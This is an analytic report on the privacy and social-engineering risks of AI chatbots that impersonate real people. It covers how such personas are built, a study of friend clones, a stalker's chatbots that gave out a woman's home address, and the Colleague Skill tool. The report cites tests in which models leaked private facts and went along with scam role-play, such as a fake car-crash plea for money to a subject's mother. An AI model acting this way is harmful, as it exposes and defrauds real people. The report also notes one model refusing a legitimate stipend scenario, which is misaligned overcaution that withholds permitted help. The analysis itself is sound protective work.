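# Privacy and social-engineering risks of AI personas that answer questions about real people

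## How an AI persona of a real person is built and how it can cause harm

An AI persona of a real person is a chatbot that answers questions as that person or about them. It uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to generate replies from records of the person (posts, messages, emails, interviews, documents). Companies and researchers also use clone, digital twin and replica to mean much the same thing. In this report, the *subject* is the real person, the subject's *traces* are the records used for the persona, the *operator* is whoever builds or publishes it, and a *visitor* is anyone who asks it questions.

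*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022), published a few months before ChatGPT came out, set out much of the framework that later researchers use. It defines a mimetic model as an algorithm that learns from one person's data and then simulates what that person would do in new situations. Its best working example was chess, where programs could already imitate particular players from records of their games. Unlike a deepfake video, which usually shows one fixed performance, a mimetic model responds to whoever is interacting with it. Most of the paper is about problems that remain when everyone knows they are dealing with a model, rather than about deception, the more obvious worry.

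A year later Patrick Yung Kang Lee, Ning Ma, Ig-Jae Kim and Dongwook Yoon, a team led from the University of British Columbia, asked 20 people how they would feel about AI clones in eight imagined scenarios. In a summary for The Conversation, the researchers group the fears into three kinds. "Doppelgänger-phobia" is fear of the clone itself and of people misusing it to exploit or displace the subject. "Identity fragmentation" is the worry that a copy erodes one's sense of being a single, unique person. "Living memories" is the worry that friends and relatives might get a false picture of the subject from the clone, or grow too attached to the clone. Because the study collected reactions to hypothetical cases from a small group, it cannot show how often these harms occur.

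### Who operates a persona, and why

The risk of harm depends largely on who operates the persona. Sometimes the operator is the subject. The company Delphi helps people publish chatbots of themselves, and its co-founder Dara Ladjevardian has one that anyone can call when he is busy. Subjects who operate their own personas choose the traces and can shut the personas down, but they have less control over what the personas say. Science News Explores' *Want your own AI double?* recounts how the influencer Caryn Marjorie turned more than 2,000 hours of her content into CarynAI, a paid companion for her followers. She shut it down after it went along with sexually explicit conversations that she had never intended.

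In other cases, someone else builds the persona without the subject's consent, and perhaps without their knowledge. This now takes little work. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that turns public experts into reusable AI instructions, needs only a name and finds the source material itself, so the expert doesn't have to take part.

A company may also offer personas as a product. Meta launched chatbots based on celebrities such as Tom Brady and Snoop Dogg in September 2023 and later dropped them (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025, *Social Media Clones*). Other firms sell simulated conversations with dead people, or build replicas from a customer's emails and social media history. The company holds the digital traces and writes the rules, and a subject who has died cannot object.

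AI personas of real people can be useful. When an engineer leaves a team, their standards for reviewing other people's work tend to be lost, and a persona might preserve some of them. The philosopher Henry Shevlin expects to run virtual office hours for students within a few years. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) argues that the term "digital twin" implies a likeness current systems do not have, but grants that the products meet real needs, such as help with grief, access to healthcare and the preservation of memories. Researchers have also proposed a persona that would predict which treatment an unconscious patient would choose. The least harmful arrangement is probably a chatbot that imitates its only user, which *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) explores as mental health support. The paper still warns that outsiders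 who gained access might reconstruct the user's private input from the chatbot's answers.

### From traces to replies

Building a persona starts with collecting the person's messages and documents. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system with ready-made importers for Slack, WeChat, email archives, PDFs and screenshots. Message histories include other people's words as well as the subject's. For *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built personas of 12 volunteers and left out messages from anyone who had not agreed to take part, but the technique does not require operators to do the same.

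The quickest way to use the traces is with a written prompt. The operator describes the subject, pastes in some samples and sends that text to the model before each question. Liu and colleagues made working clones of social media users from a prompt and the users' conversations. Shi and colleagues gave their prompted models a chat excerpt of 15 to 38 messages.

A prompt can hold only a limited amount of text, so an operator with a large set of records can use retrieval. The records are stored outside the model. When a visitor asks a question, software finds the relevant records and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. Shi and colleagues had up to 11 years of messages. A plain search tended to return outdated or disconnected fragments, so they had a language model condense conversations into "memories", group those into larger episodes, and condense the episodes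 into broad themes. To answer a question, the system picked a theme and then narrowed its search to the details within it.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Each training example is a real conversation up to some point, and the model learns to produce the reply that the subject actually sent. In Shi and colleagues' tests, this captured tone better than prompting did. People who knew the subject chatted by text for three minutes and then judged whether they had been talking to the real person. They said yes 44% of the time for the best fine-tuned version, 25% for the best prompted version, and 71% for the real person. Training on 500 examples was enough to match the best prompted version, and the computing cost less than $5. However, the prompted models dated from 2024, and today's may not need the extra training.

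The newest method is the persona skill, a portable file of instructions that makes an AI agent act like the subject. A model writes the file from the traces, a process developers call "distillation". *CounterPersona* (2026) explains that this process extracts rules and habits into reusable files. It doesn't change any model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), unlike distillation elsewhere in AI, which means training one model on another's output.

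The choice of method settles where the subject's personal facts end up, and so what it would take to get them out again.

| Method | Where the facts sit | What removing one takes |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | In the text sent with each question | Deleting the line |
| Retrieval | In a store of records outside the model | Deleting the record and any summaries that drew on it |
| Fine-tuning | Spread through the model's parameters | Retraining without the record; shortcuts may only hide the fact |
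| Persona skill | In readable text files | Editing the file, its archived versions and every copy that others have made |

Deleting a record is harder when the persona was fine-tuned on it. According to *Scrub It Out!* (2025), the sure way to remove a record's influence is to retrain the whole model without it. This is practical for a persona that cost five dollars to train, provided that the operator kept the traces and is willing. It is not feasible for facts that a large model absorbed in its original training, so researchers have looked for ways to make a model "unlearn" them instead. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested five such methods in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They trained a model on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people and then had it forget some of them. After one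 method, the model mostly answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, because the method had pushed the correct letters and digits to the bottom of its ranking of likely next characters. The researchers recovered up to 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes by picking the *least* likely letter or digit at each step. This requires the model's internal scores, which are hidden from a visitor at a chat window but available to the operator and to anyone who gets hold of a copy of the model.

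### Five harmless posts

Marta, an invented example, writes five posts in a year. She shows the first beans from her allotment, which is four minutes from her front door. She complains that the last number 14 bus leaves before her late shift ends. She congratulates the children's ward where she works on winning a prize. She thanks her neighbour Joan for feeding the cat, "as every August". She asks whether anyone would like to run with her on Tuesday evenings. Somebody then builds a persona from these posts and lets strangers question it.

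The most obvious harm is that the persona repeats what is in its records. For example, a visitor asks about pets, and the reply mentions Joan, the cat and August. The persona may also reveal such details without being asked. Shi and colleagues observed models with a memory store inserting remembered details into conversations where they did not belong.

A visitor can also infer things Marta never wrote. The allotment and the bus route together narrow down where she lives, and the mentions of her cat suggest that her home is empty every August. Language models are good at this kind of inference, and a later section covers the evidence. Inference also makes a persona hard to clean, because removing names and addresses leaves the clues in place. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (Xiang, Zhang et al., 2026) points out this problem for persona skills in particular.

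A persona can also be used to rehearse manipulating its subject. Someone who wants something from Marta can try a dozen openings on the persona, then use the one that gets the warmest answer on her. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a job applicant who rehearses with a model of the interviewer and learns that the interviewer likes baseball, owns two dogs and went through a painful divorce. Learning such things in person usually means revealing something about yourself, because the other person is assessing you too. Rehearsing with a model removes that exposure, and the subject never learns that it happened. The rehearsal is more useful when the persona is more faithful. With only five posts to go on, the persona would mostly reflect the model's general idea of a friendly hospital worker, but ten years of messages could make it much more like Marta.

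The persona can also be used to deceive Marta or people who trust her. For example, Joan might get a note in Marta's style asking her to leave the spare key under a flowerpot. Using personal details this way to get information, money or access is social engineering. All the models that Shi and colleagues tested eventually complied with requests to play out scenarios of financial deception. One, in the role of a subject, generated a message telling the subject's mother about a car crash and requesting help with a medical bill of more than $2,000.

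A persona can also make things up. It may give the wrong street for Marta's home, sending a visitor to a stranger's door, or invent an insult when asked what she thinks of a colleague. McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that good personas are more dangerous here than bad ones, because a visitor who has found the earlier answers convincing will believe a false one. Some builders check for invented material. For example, the *mimeo* tool compares quotations with the source text and drops those that do not match, but it does not remove invented claims that aren't presented as quotations.

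### Was it not public already?

A persona can add risk even when it draws only on public information, such as the five posts that Marta published herself and that any search engine would find. A search engine returns a list of pages, and the reader has to know what to look for and put the pieces together. A profile page contains only what its subject chose to put there. A persona has the scattered facts in one place and answers follow-up questions. An ordinary AI assistant with web search can now do much of this too, but it does not normally speak as Marta. "I'm usually home by nine on Tuesdays" sounds as if it comes from Marta herself, even when it is only a guess. The added risk may be small in some cases, such as a persona of a prominent author built from the author's books.

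Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, using public information about a person can still violate their privacy. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, developed the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which older accounts of privacy had not explained satisfactorily. In her view, privacy requires information to flow in ways that fit the norms of the setting. A patient who tells a doctor about symptoms loses no privacy, even though the symptoms are no longer secret. To judge a flow, Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, specifies who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes (the "transmission principle").

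Marta shared her thanks to Joan with her acquaintances as a courtesy. Through the persona, software passes the same fact to an unknown visitor, on terms she didn't set. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about street cameras. Passers-by could always see you, but you could see them too, whereas you can't see who is watching through a camera. She also asks whether the norms for a simple piece of data are enough to govern what someone infers from it, as when a visitor infers that Marta's house is empty.

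Under the theory, some personas are acceptable. For example, a persona that gives a departed engineer's review checklist to the engineer's old team is sharing it roughly as intended. The theory is less helpful where norms have yet to form, and few people have settled expectations about chatbots of private individuals. Operators also cannot safely let the model decide who should receive information. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, simulated conversations in which one language model held private information and another tried to get it. The models holding the information shared it with recipients who had no right to it, as well as with those who legitimately needed it.

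## A study in which people questioned AI clones of their friends

In the first half of 2024, 18 people questioned AI personas of their friends in a study by Liu and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and two Korean institutes. The researchers built working chatbots of six real people, who later read the transcripts. Most of the study concerns imagined products, because the team wanted to learn how personas might change social media.

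The study consisted of 38 interviews with 32 people, in three rounds. In the first, 14 users of Facebook, X or LinkedIn looked through a workbook of eight possible uses for an AI persona of themselves, such as liking and commenting on friends' posts or turning down invitations. Six of the 14 then each provided 100 messages from their accounts and recruited three friends. In the second round, those 18 friends looked at mock-ups of six of the uses and chatted for five minutes with the persona of the friend who had recruited them. In the third, the six recruiters returned to read the chats.

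The researchers built simple chatbots by pasting each subject's messages into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4 and telling it to follow the subject's style and keep its answers short. They gave it no rule about what to withhold. They also told it to introduce itself as the subject if anyone asked, so the interviewer had to tell visitors that they were talking to an AI.

This design is useful for learning what people want and fear from a persona, but poorly suited to measuring how much harm one does. All the participants were between 19 and 34, every visitor was a friend of the subject, and the 18 chats totaled an hour and a half. The researchers did not ask anyone to try to extract secrets, and they report no case of a chatbot revealing sensitive information. Later work on AI copies of co-workers did measure leakage. The model is also old. A current one could work from far more than 100 messages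 and would probably imitate them better. That would make some of the participants' complaints about clumsy imitation out of date and some of their privacy worries more serious.

### The Interactive Profile

The use that matters most for privacy is what Liu and colleagues call the Interactive Profile, a persona that anyone in the subject's network can question. The six chatbots were working versions of it. The researchers envisioned mainly acquaintances and strangers as visitors, although only friends tried it. They expected subjects to use it to make friends and visitors to use it to get information.

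Visitors did like the persona as a source of information. Liu and colleagues compare it to a "personal wiki" where people can look up basic facts about the subject, find shared interests and get a sense of what talking to the subject would be like. One visitor found the answers fast and relevant, and thought they would suit someone who would otherwise read the subject's profile. A visitor could also use the persona to decide whether the subject was worth getting to know.

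Some subjects were less happy about this. One worried about encouraging "stalker tendencies", because people could learn about a subject without the subject knowing. Another, whose own persona was among the six, thought people could use a persona for manipulation by "understanding the psyche of the target". The researchers add the risk of a one-sided ("parasocial") relationship, in which a visitor comes to feel close to a subject who has barely heard of them. In the third round, interviewers asked subjects how they would feel if a stranger or acquaintance grew closer to them through the persona, with no reciprocation needed, so it is hard to tell how many would have thought of this risk unprompted.

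The fears are still plausible, because a stalker would want the same things the visitors liked. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compare rehearsing for a first date on a model of the other person with asking one of that person's friends for advice. But a friend can refuse, ask why you want to know, or tell the person about the conversation later. The six subjects found out what visitors had asked only because the researchers showed them the chats. With a real product, whether subjects saw the chats would depend on the operator.

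### A childhood friend and a new colleague

Subjects also doubted that a persona would adapt its behavior to different people. One contrasted talking to a childhood friend with talking to a colleague they had met a week earlier. A persona that learned from chats with the childhood friend might speak to the colleague in the same way, which could embarrass the subject even if the imitation were excellent.

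Researchers use the term context collapse for this merging of audiences that a person normally keeps apart. Marwick and boyd (2011), in *I Tweet Honestly, I Tweet Passionately*, studied how Twitter users cope with it, for instance by concealing some subjects or aiming a post at several audiences at once. In a post reproduced on downes.ca, boyd recalls an early example from the social network Friendster, where gay men, geeks and Burning Man festival-goers discovered that they were all on the same site. Privacy settings alone do not solve the problem, because even a private account brings together groups who would not normally meet, as Marwick and boyd explain in a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust.

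Direct messages used to let people escape context collapse, because they could adjust what they wrote to the one person reading it. A persona brings the problem into private conversations too. Each of the study's chatbots had this weakness because it used the same prompt, containing the same 100 messages, for every visitor. The prompt included nothing like Facebook's option to show a post to some friends and hide it from others.

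Liu and colleagues treat context collapse mainly as a threat to the subject's reputation, through the wrong tone or the wrong style for the platform. But a persona that chats to a new colleague as if to an old friend may also reveal facts, such as that the subject is looking for another job. Under Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, that is a privacy violation even if the subject has told a dozen friends. The paper *Context Collapse* (2026) finds a similar problem in the workplace, where generative AI systems have very few ways to separate stored information by the user's different roles.

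### The wrong film

In the study's clearest error, a visitor asked a friend's persona to name the worst film the friend had ever watched, and it answered *The Room*, which people online often call the worst film ever made. The visitor knew that the friend had never seen it and would have given a much more particular answer, and trusted the persona less after that. Liu and colleagues found that the chatbots usually gave generic or vague answers when they lacked the information. Another visitor found a persona so much friendlier than its subject that it felt like being "catfished", or deceived by a false identity online.

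A stranger would have had no reason to doubt the answer about the film. Five of the visitors expected a persona to influence them more if they knew the subject less well, and one of them said it would provide "some sort of baseline" for judging a new person.

Even a suspicious stranger would struggle to find the error. In *From Role to Person*, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) discuss AI agents that stand in for absent colleagues. They argue that a visitor who doubts such an agent's answer has three possible explanations: the agent has an incomplete picture of the subject, the model has made something up, or the visitor doesn't know what the subject really thinks. The friend who asked about films could rule out the third, but someone who has met only the persona has nothing to check it against. The argument comes from design discussions, not an experiment, but it fits what happened in this study.

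Strangers, the people most likely to believe a clone's mistake, are also the least likely to mention it, so it is less likely to be corrected. Visitors told Liu and colleagues that they would ignore most mistakes because raising them would be awkward. They would raise a mistake mainly when it was serious and the subject was a close friend. The subjects all said they would correct mistakes, but they can do that only if they hear about them.

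### Would guardrails be easy to add?

Liu and colleagues write that stalking and manipulation could have dire consequences, but that these are "easily avoided if the appropriate guardrails are put in place". Most participants did not mention the danger, which the researchers attribute to an assumption that the people being represented would control what information the persona could use. If so, the participants' silence is weak evidence that the Interactive Profile is safe, because they were judging it as if it had a safety feature they had only imagined.

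The six subjects did have some control, because they supplied the messages and could presumably leave out any they liked. This safeguard prevents a persona from repeating an omitted message, although the persona may still infer the same fact from other messages. But the choice applies to every visitor, so a subject cannot let close friends ask about a divorce without also letting a new colleague ask. Liu and colleagues note that subjects may find it hard to control what a persona discloses to whom.

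Deciding visitor by visitor is harder, partly because people disagree about what is acceptable. In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed 169 people scenarios in which someone passes on private information against the usual norms. Each scenario had nine versions, ranging from vague and anonymous to detailed and named. Participants accepted half of the disclosures overall, but 74% of the vaguest and 29% of the most explicit. The researchers then gave language models a person's decisions in six scenarios and had them predict that person's decisions in another. The best model, GPT-5.4, was right 72% of the time, where guessing would score about 50%. The scenarios involved messages between people rather than personas, and newer models may do better. But even a 10% error rate would be too high for a persona with access to someone's medical history.

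A model may also reveal facts even when the rule is clear. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark that tests whether models with stored personal facts use only those that suit the task and the recipient. Leading models broke the rules for up to 69% of the facts tested. Blanket refusal, however, can block legitimate requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to play the characters in Ebead and colleagues' simulated conversations, even in a scenario where a university worker needed a student's bank details to arrange a stipend.

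Subjects also cannot consent on behalf of everyone they write to. Personal conversations may include a relative's address or a friend's sexual history, both examples from *Who are you?* (2026). Restricting who may ask questions and denying the model access to some facts is safer than relying on the model to withhold information, but it is too strong to say that operators can do this "easily".

### Subjects want control, visitors want accuracy

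Guardrails also make a persona less useful to its visitors. Liu and colleagues argue that subjects should own their personas because people have a right to control the use of their identity. But visitors are the ones who spend time with the persona, and they wanted an accurate substitute for the person, while subjects wanted to save effort without risking their privacy or reputation. Most subjects preferred a persona that showed only their good side, but when the researchers asked participants to think as visitors, they preferred a more truthful one.

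Visitors and subjects also disagreed about disclosure. Visitors almost always wanted to know when they were dealing with a persona, but some subjects were reluctant to admit using one in case it made them look bad. The Interactive Profile avoids this dispute because its visitors are supposed to know from the start that they are talking to a persona.

Removing messages for privacy can make the persona less accurate, because the model may fill the gaps with inventions, as it did with the film. An operator could instruct the persona to say when it lacks information, which the study's prompt did not do. Andersson and Elmqvist suggest showing visitors the document behind an answer, so that they can tell what the subject wrote from what the model inferred. That would work well for a colleague asking about a project brief, but on a social media profile it could show a stranger the subject's original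 message.

The interviewers asked visitors to choose between data privacy and an accurate persona, but the paper gives no tally of their answers. Many of the subjects found practical uses, such as sending introductions to new contacts, more appealing than the Interactive Profile. That reluctance protects them only while they run the chatbot themselves, because anyone else who had 100 of their messages could build the same chatbot with the same short prompt.

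## A stalker's chatbots that gave out a woman's home address

James Florence Jr., an information technology worker from Plymouth, Massachusetts, made at least three chatbots of a woman he knew and put them on two websites. A visitor who asked where she lived could get her real home address, followed by "Why don't you come over?" Florence admitted this in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), which accompanied his guilty plea. He created the chatbots between about September 2023 and July 2024, while harassing her in many other ways.

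According to an FBI agent's affidavit quoted in 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform*, Florence had entered the woman's address, date of birth, job, education, hobbies and usual style of dress, the names and jobs of her husband and a close friend, and the date of her mother's death. Unlike the clones in Liu and colleagues' study, Florence's chatbots needed only a list of facts. They may have sounded nothing like her, but that would not have made them safer, because the address was correct.

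Posting less online would have done little to protect the woman. Florence had been a guest at parties in her home, according to the Plymouth Independent's *Plymouth man allegedly cyberstalked professor online for years*, and agents later found passwords associated with her on his computer. In terms of contextual integrity, he took information a friend would know and gave it to strangers on a sex-chat site.

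### The campaign around the chatbots

The chatbots came late in a much longer campaign. Florence targeted more than a dozen Massachusetts women over 16 years, starting as early as 2008, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025). He used over 60 accounts on nearly 30 platforms to impersonate and harass the women. He posted thousands of fake sexual images, often with names and addresses, and urged others to contact the women. On July 23, 2025, a federal judge sentenced him to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release.

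Other accounts give shorter periods. News reports of his arrest said seven years, because the original complaint concerned one woman, whom he began stalking in late 2017. The U.S. Attorney's Office's announcement of the plea agreement, *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade Long Cyberstalking Campaign*, gives a start date of January 2014. *Incident 916* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, dates his "AI-driven tactics" from around 2017. That date fits the start of the woman's stalking better than his use of chatbots, which the court papers place in 2023 and 2024.

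Florence had been impersonating women for years before he used chatbots. In 2017 he posted an ad in the casual-sex section of Craigslist, posing as one of them. He made an online profile of another woman that combined invented sexual preferences with her real address. With a chatbot, he no longer had to write the replies himself.

### What a chatbot adds to an address on a forum

The woman's address was already online when Florence made the chatbots, so a determined harasser could have found her without them. By February 2023 he had posted it, with a photo of her driver's license, on a website for shaming women. In May he put it on other public sites along with her email addresses and account passwords.

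The chatbot mainly added the appearance of consent. The forum posts called on readers to humiliate the woman, so anyone who used her address knew she would not welcome it. But when a chatbot speaks as her and invites the user over, someone who would never threaten a stranger might go to her door because he thinks she wants him there.

The fake Craigslist ad created the same false impression, but its text was fixed. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions and respond to doubts from many visitors at once, even while Florence is asleep. Its replies also appear in private chats, so a woman who searches for her own name won't find them and save a copy as evidence, as she might with a forum thread.

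In one respect the chatbot was a weaker lure than the ad, because people on a role-play site expect fiction rather than the real people they would expect on Craigslist. Mozilla's *CrushOn.AI* (2024) recorded that one of the two sites, CrushOn.ai, displayed a notice in its chats that "Everything AI says is made up!" A visitor who believed this would have taken the address for part of the story. But the notice was wrong about these chatbots, and a visitor who looked up the woman's name could have found the forum posts and learned that she was real.

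### Did anyone act on it?

The court papers describe what a chatbot "could provide". The FBI agent based this on subscriber information for one chatbot and a conversation with a chatbot administrator, so the evidence is about how Florence had set up the chatbot. The statement of facts does not record anyone asking for the address, receiving it or going to the house. A Guardian headline reproduced in the AI Incident Database says that he used chatbots "to lure strangers to her home". The invitation is good evidence that he was trying to lure people there, but not that anyone came.

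The Plymouth Independent reports that the woman received at least 60 distressing texts, emails and calls from unknown senders. Some threatened to send fake images to people she worked with unless she supplied real ones. However, the statement of facts attributes those threats to the posts on the shaming website, and Florence had put her details on at least 15 sites. It is therefore unclear how many of the messages, if any, came from people who had used the chatbots.

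The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that the developer of Seewa AI, a small companion site, can read every conversation on it. If the two platforms in this case kept similar logs, investigators could have searched them for the address, but the statement of facts mentions no such search.

Impersonation also does harm when nobody comes to the victim's home. Another of Florence's victims, after learning of fake accounts in her name, became nervous about going to the grocery store in case someone there thought they had talked to her online. These were ordinary accounts, and a chatbot could lead many more people to think they had talked to her.

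### The platforms' rules and checks

The AI Incident Database lists the two platforms as CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI. Both let users write characters for other people to chat with. 404 Media reported that, at the time of the arrest, CrushOn banned "real life images", including images of people "you may personally know". It is unclear whether the ban covered a name and address in text. CrushOn advertised chat with "no filter" and ran partly on a modified, "uncensored" version of Llama, Meta's freely available model. Mozilla reviewed the site in February 2024, while Florence was making his chatbots, and found characters on the first page of the catalog that broke CrushOn's guidelines. The site's terms of use made users solely responsible for what they posted.

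JanitorAI's current rules are much more specific. Its *Harassment* page, last edited in 2026, prohibits sharing anyone's home address or workplace without their explicit consent. It also prohibits bots modeled on an identifiable private person, even if the bot has a different name or doesn't look like them. Florence's chatbots would break both rules, though the rules may have been different in 2023 and 2024.

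Enforcement still depends heavily on someone noticing the bot. Anyone can report one through a button on its page, an email or a ticket, and moderators review every report, according to JanitorAI's *How To Report Content* (2025). They can remove a bot without warning and close its creator's account, according to JanitorAI's *Content Guidelines Glossary*. The site also uses AI to screen images (JanitorAI, 2025), but an image filter will not catch an address in a character's description. Such a bot can go unreported because its subject may not know it exists, and a visitor used to seeing invented characters on the site may not realize that this one is a real woman.

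It is not clear who found Florence's chatbots, who took them down, or when. The court papers give the dates he created them, so they may have stayed online after July 2024. Investigators identified him through his other accounts. They traced abusive Twitter accounts to a Google email address, and AT&T linked that address's recovery phone number to him.

Other material was hard to remove even after the arrest. Twitter refused to take down an account that impersonated one of the women, and the account was still public in February 2025. Victims in the United States now have a faster way to get intimate images removed under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law. Discord, for example, promises to review such reports within 48 hours, though it asks for a separate report for each item. The law would probably cover fake nudes on a chatbot's profile, but not an address that the chatbot gives in conversation.

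A careful operator can limit who questions a persona and what it reveals, but this operator wanted strangers to have the address, so any safeguard had to come from the platforms. They could have scanned each character's description for street addresses, phone numbers and email addresses before publishing it, and sent any matches to a moderator. This would cost the platforms little, and it would probably have caught the chatbot that the FBI agent described. It would also flag fictional characters with fictional addresses and miss a bot that gave only a woman's full name and employer. Blocking chatbots from playing real people would cover more cases.

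### Cyberstalking law

Prosecutors were able to charge Florence without a law about AI. He pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse images, which agents had found on one of his hard drives. The cyberstalking statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2261A(2)(B), applies to someone who uses the internet for a course of conduct intended to harass or intimidate a person. The conduct must cause, be an attempt to cause, or be reasonably likely to cause substantial emotional distress. Prosecutors therefore did not have to prove that any visitor to the chatbots had used the woman's address. The statement of facts covers the chatbots in one paragraph, as part of his conduct against her.

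Prosecutors must show both the intent and a pattern of acts, so the statute suits a case against a man with dozens of fake accounts but would be harder to use against someone who published a single chatbot of a former colleague as a joke. Prosecutors charged only Florence, not the platforms.

It is hard to tell from the sentence how seriously the court took the chatbots. Each cyberstalking count carried up to five years in prison and the child sexual abuse images up to 20, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Man Who Cyberstalked More Than a Half Dozen Women*. The prosecutor asked for nine years in total and the defense for 57 months, the Plymouth Independent reported.

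### How common are such cases?

Prosecutions over a chatbot that poses as a living private person appear to be rare. Other recent stalking cases involve AI in different ways. WSB-TV's *Man indicted in AI-fueled cyberstalking scheme targeting Georgia college student* (2026) reports allegations of fake social media accounts, racist messages and AI-generated nude images. Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says* covers a man accused of stalking women in several states, where the chatbot allegedly encouraged him rather than posing as a victim.

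Chatbots of private people have also appeared outside court cases. In 2024 someone made one of a murdered teenager on Character.AI, a large role-play platform, without the family's consent. The company removed it and apologized, according to Futurism. In March 2025, a mother who was suing the company over her 14-year-old son's suicide found chatbots of him on the same site, according to Nolan's *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* (2025). These cases are only partly comparable to the stalker's, because the subjects had died and the reported harm was their families' distress. Character.AI's guidelines prohibit impersonating real people, including private individuals, without their permission, according to ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition*, an outside record of the company's terms.

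Nobody has a reliable count of such chatbots. Character.AI hosts about 18 million chatbots, public by default, and *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) notes that they can depict real people. An earlier survey of the site, *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025), missed the private chatbots and some of the public ones. Even with a complete list, researchers could not easily tell whether a character's name and street were invented or belonged to a real woman. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and there are probably many more.

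Stricter rules on the large platforms may also push some of these chatbots elsewhere. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that users banned from the big sites are moving to small, uncensored ones, many run by a single developer. One of these, Seewa AI, took its developer three weeks to build.

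## Colleague Skill: AI copies of co-workers, and a test of what they reveal

Colleague Skill, a free tool that went viral in China in April 2026, can gather a person's messages and documents automatically and turn them into a persona skill. Florence, by contrast, typed the woman's details into his chatbots himself. Colleague Skill was first intended for copying co-workers who had left. Hou (2026) reports in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* that Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built it in four hours. It appeared on March 30 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

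Zhou has said he wants to keep the knowledge that a company loses when someone leaves. He also told a Chinese newspaper that the project began as a stunt, prompted by layoffs and by companies asking employees to automate themselves, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is workflow distillation*. Within five days it had more than 10,000 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, according to City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026). The World of Chinese's *Humans Distilled* (2026) puts the five-day figure at 6,600. By August the total had passed 20,000, and the tool is now called Distilly. Stars indicate interest in the project but don't measure how many co-workers the tool has copied.

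### What the tool collects

The operator first names the subject and chooses where to get the records. Zhou and colleagues advertise that for Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging app known abroad as Lark, a name is enough and the rest is automatic. A copy of the tool's instructions on skills.sh includes a command that takes a group chat and a person's name and fetches up to 500 messages. Other sources need more work, since Slack requires an administrator to install a bot and WeChat users have to export their chat history first. Operators upload other files by hand.

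None of these steps involves the subject. The Slack administrator works for the company, and anyone with a WeChat conversation on their phone can export both sides of it. In practice, collection is limited only by what the operator can already see. ClawHub's *Create Colleague*, an automated audit of a re-uploaded copy, found that one collection script reuses the operator's logged-in browser and can reach every Feishu document and chat open to that operator. The operator need not be an employer; Amber Li, a tech worker in Shanghai, copied a former co-worker as an experiment.

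The tool can also build a skill without any records, using only the operator's description of the subject. The project's example is a backend engineer at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, whom the operator has labeled a "blame-shifter". When a visitor suggests that the engineer caused a bug, the persona points to other changes made around the same time. The example is a joke about office life, but a similar persona of a real engineer could damage their reputation without leaking any facts. Visitors would hear the operator's opinion of the engineer in what sounds like the engineer's own voice.

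### One file for the work, another for the person

A model analyzes the material and writes two main documents. The first, `work.md`, covers the subject's responsibilities, procedures, technical standards and lessons from past projects. For example, an engineer's file might include an instruction for an agent reviewing new code to check authentication and data exposure before minor issues. The second, `persona.md`, describes how the subject writes, makes decisions and deals with people. The tool combines the two documents into one skill and also produces a separate skill from each.

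The operator can correct the result by typing something like "he would not say that". The tool then records the situation, the wrong behavior and the right one, and archives the old version so the operator can restore it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can build in the operator's bias. The subject has no role in this process unless the operator offers one.

The tool's most useful privacy feature is that it keeps the two documents separate. A team that only wants a departed engineer's review checklist can run the work skill without imitating the engineer. This makes impersonation harder, but the work file may still contain private facts, since incident notes often record who made the mistake.

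Zhou and colleagues do not claim that a skill reproduces the person faithfully or helps anyone do better work. Users' opinions differ. Li called her copy of a co-worker "surprisingly good", down to the punctuation habits. A gaming company in Shandong province made an AI copy of a departed human resources specialist, but a colleague called it "a bit dumb" and said it could handle only simple instructions.

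### Former partners and public figures

The tool has two other versions, for relationships and for celebrities. The celebrity version works from books, interviews and other public material, and checks whether the finished skill cites sources and states its limits. The relationship version covers partners, exes, parents and friends. It organizes private messages into a description of how the person expresses themselves, what triggers their emotions, and how they behave in conflicts and make up afterwards. The project's instructions recommend long chat histories that include both fights and reconciliations.

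Such a file about an ex could be very dangerous. A list of what upsets a woman and what wins her over is close to a manual for manipulating her, even if everything in it is true and none of it is secret. An abusive former partner is also likely to have the years of messages that the tool works best with.

The project's relationship demo is gentler, but it also shows how a persona can mislead its operator. The persona is based on half a year of chats with the operator's crush. When the operator asks whether the crush thought about them today, it answers, "I did, a little bit," though the real person never said so. Other developers made similar tools, including an "ex-skill" that uses WeChat messages to imitate a former partner. City News Service quotes a user who said that after 20 gigabytes of screenshots and $300 in computing costs, it "told me she never loved me".

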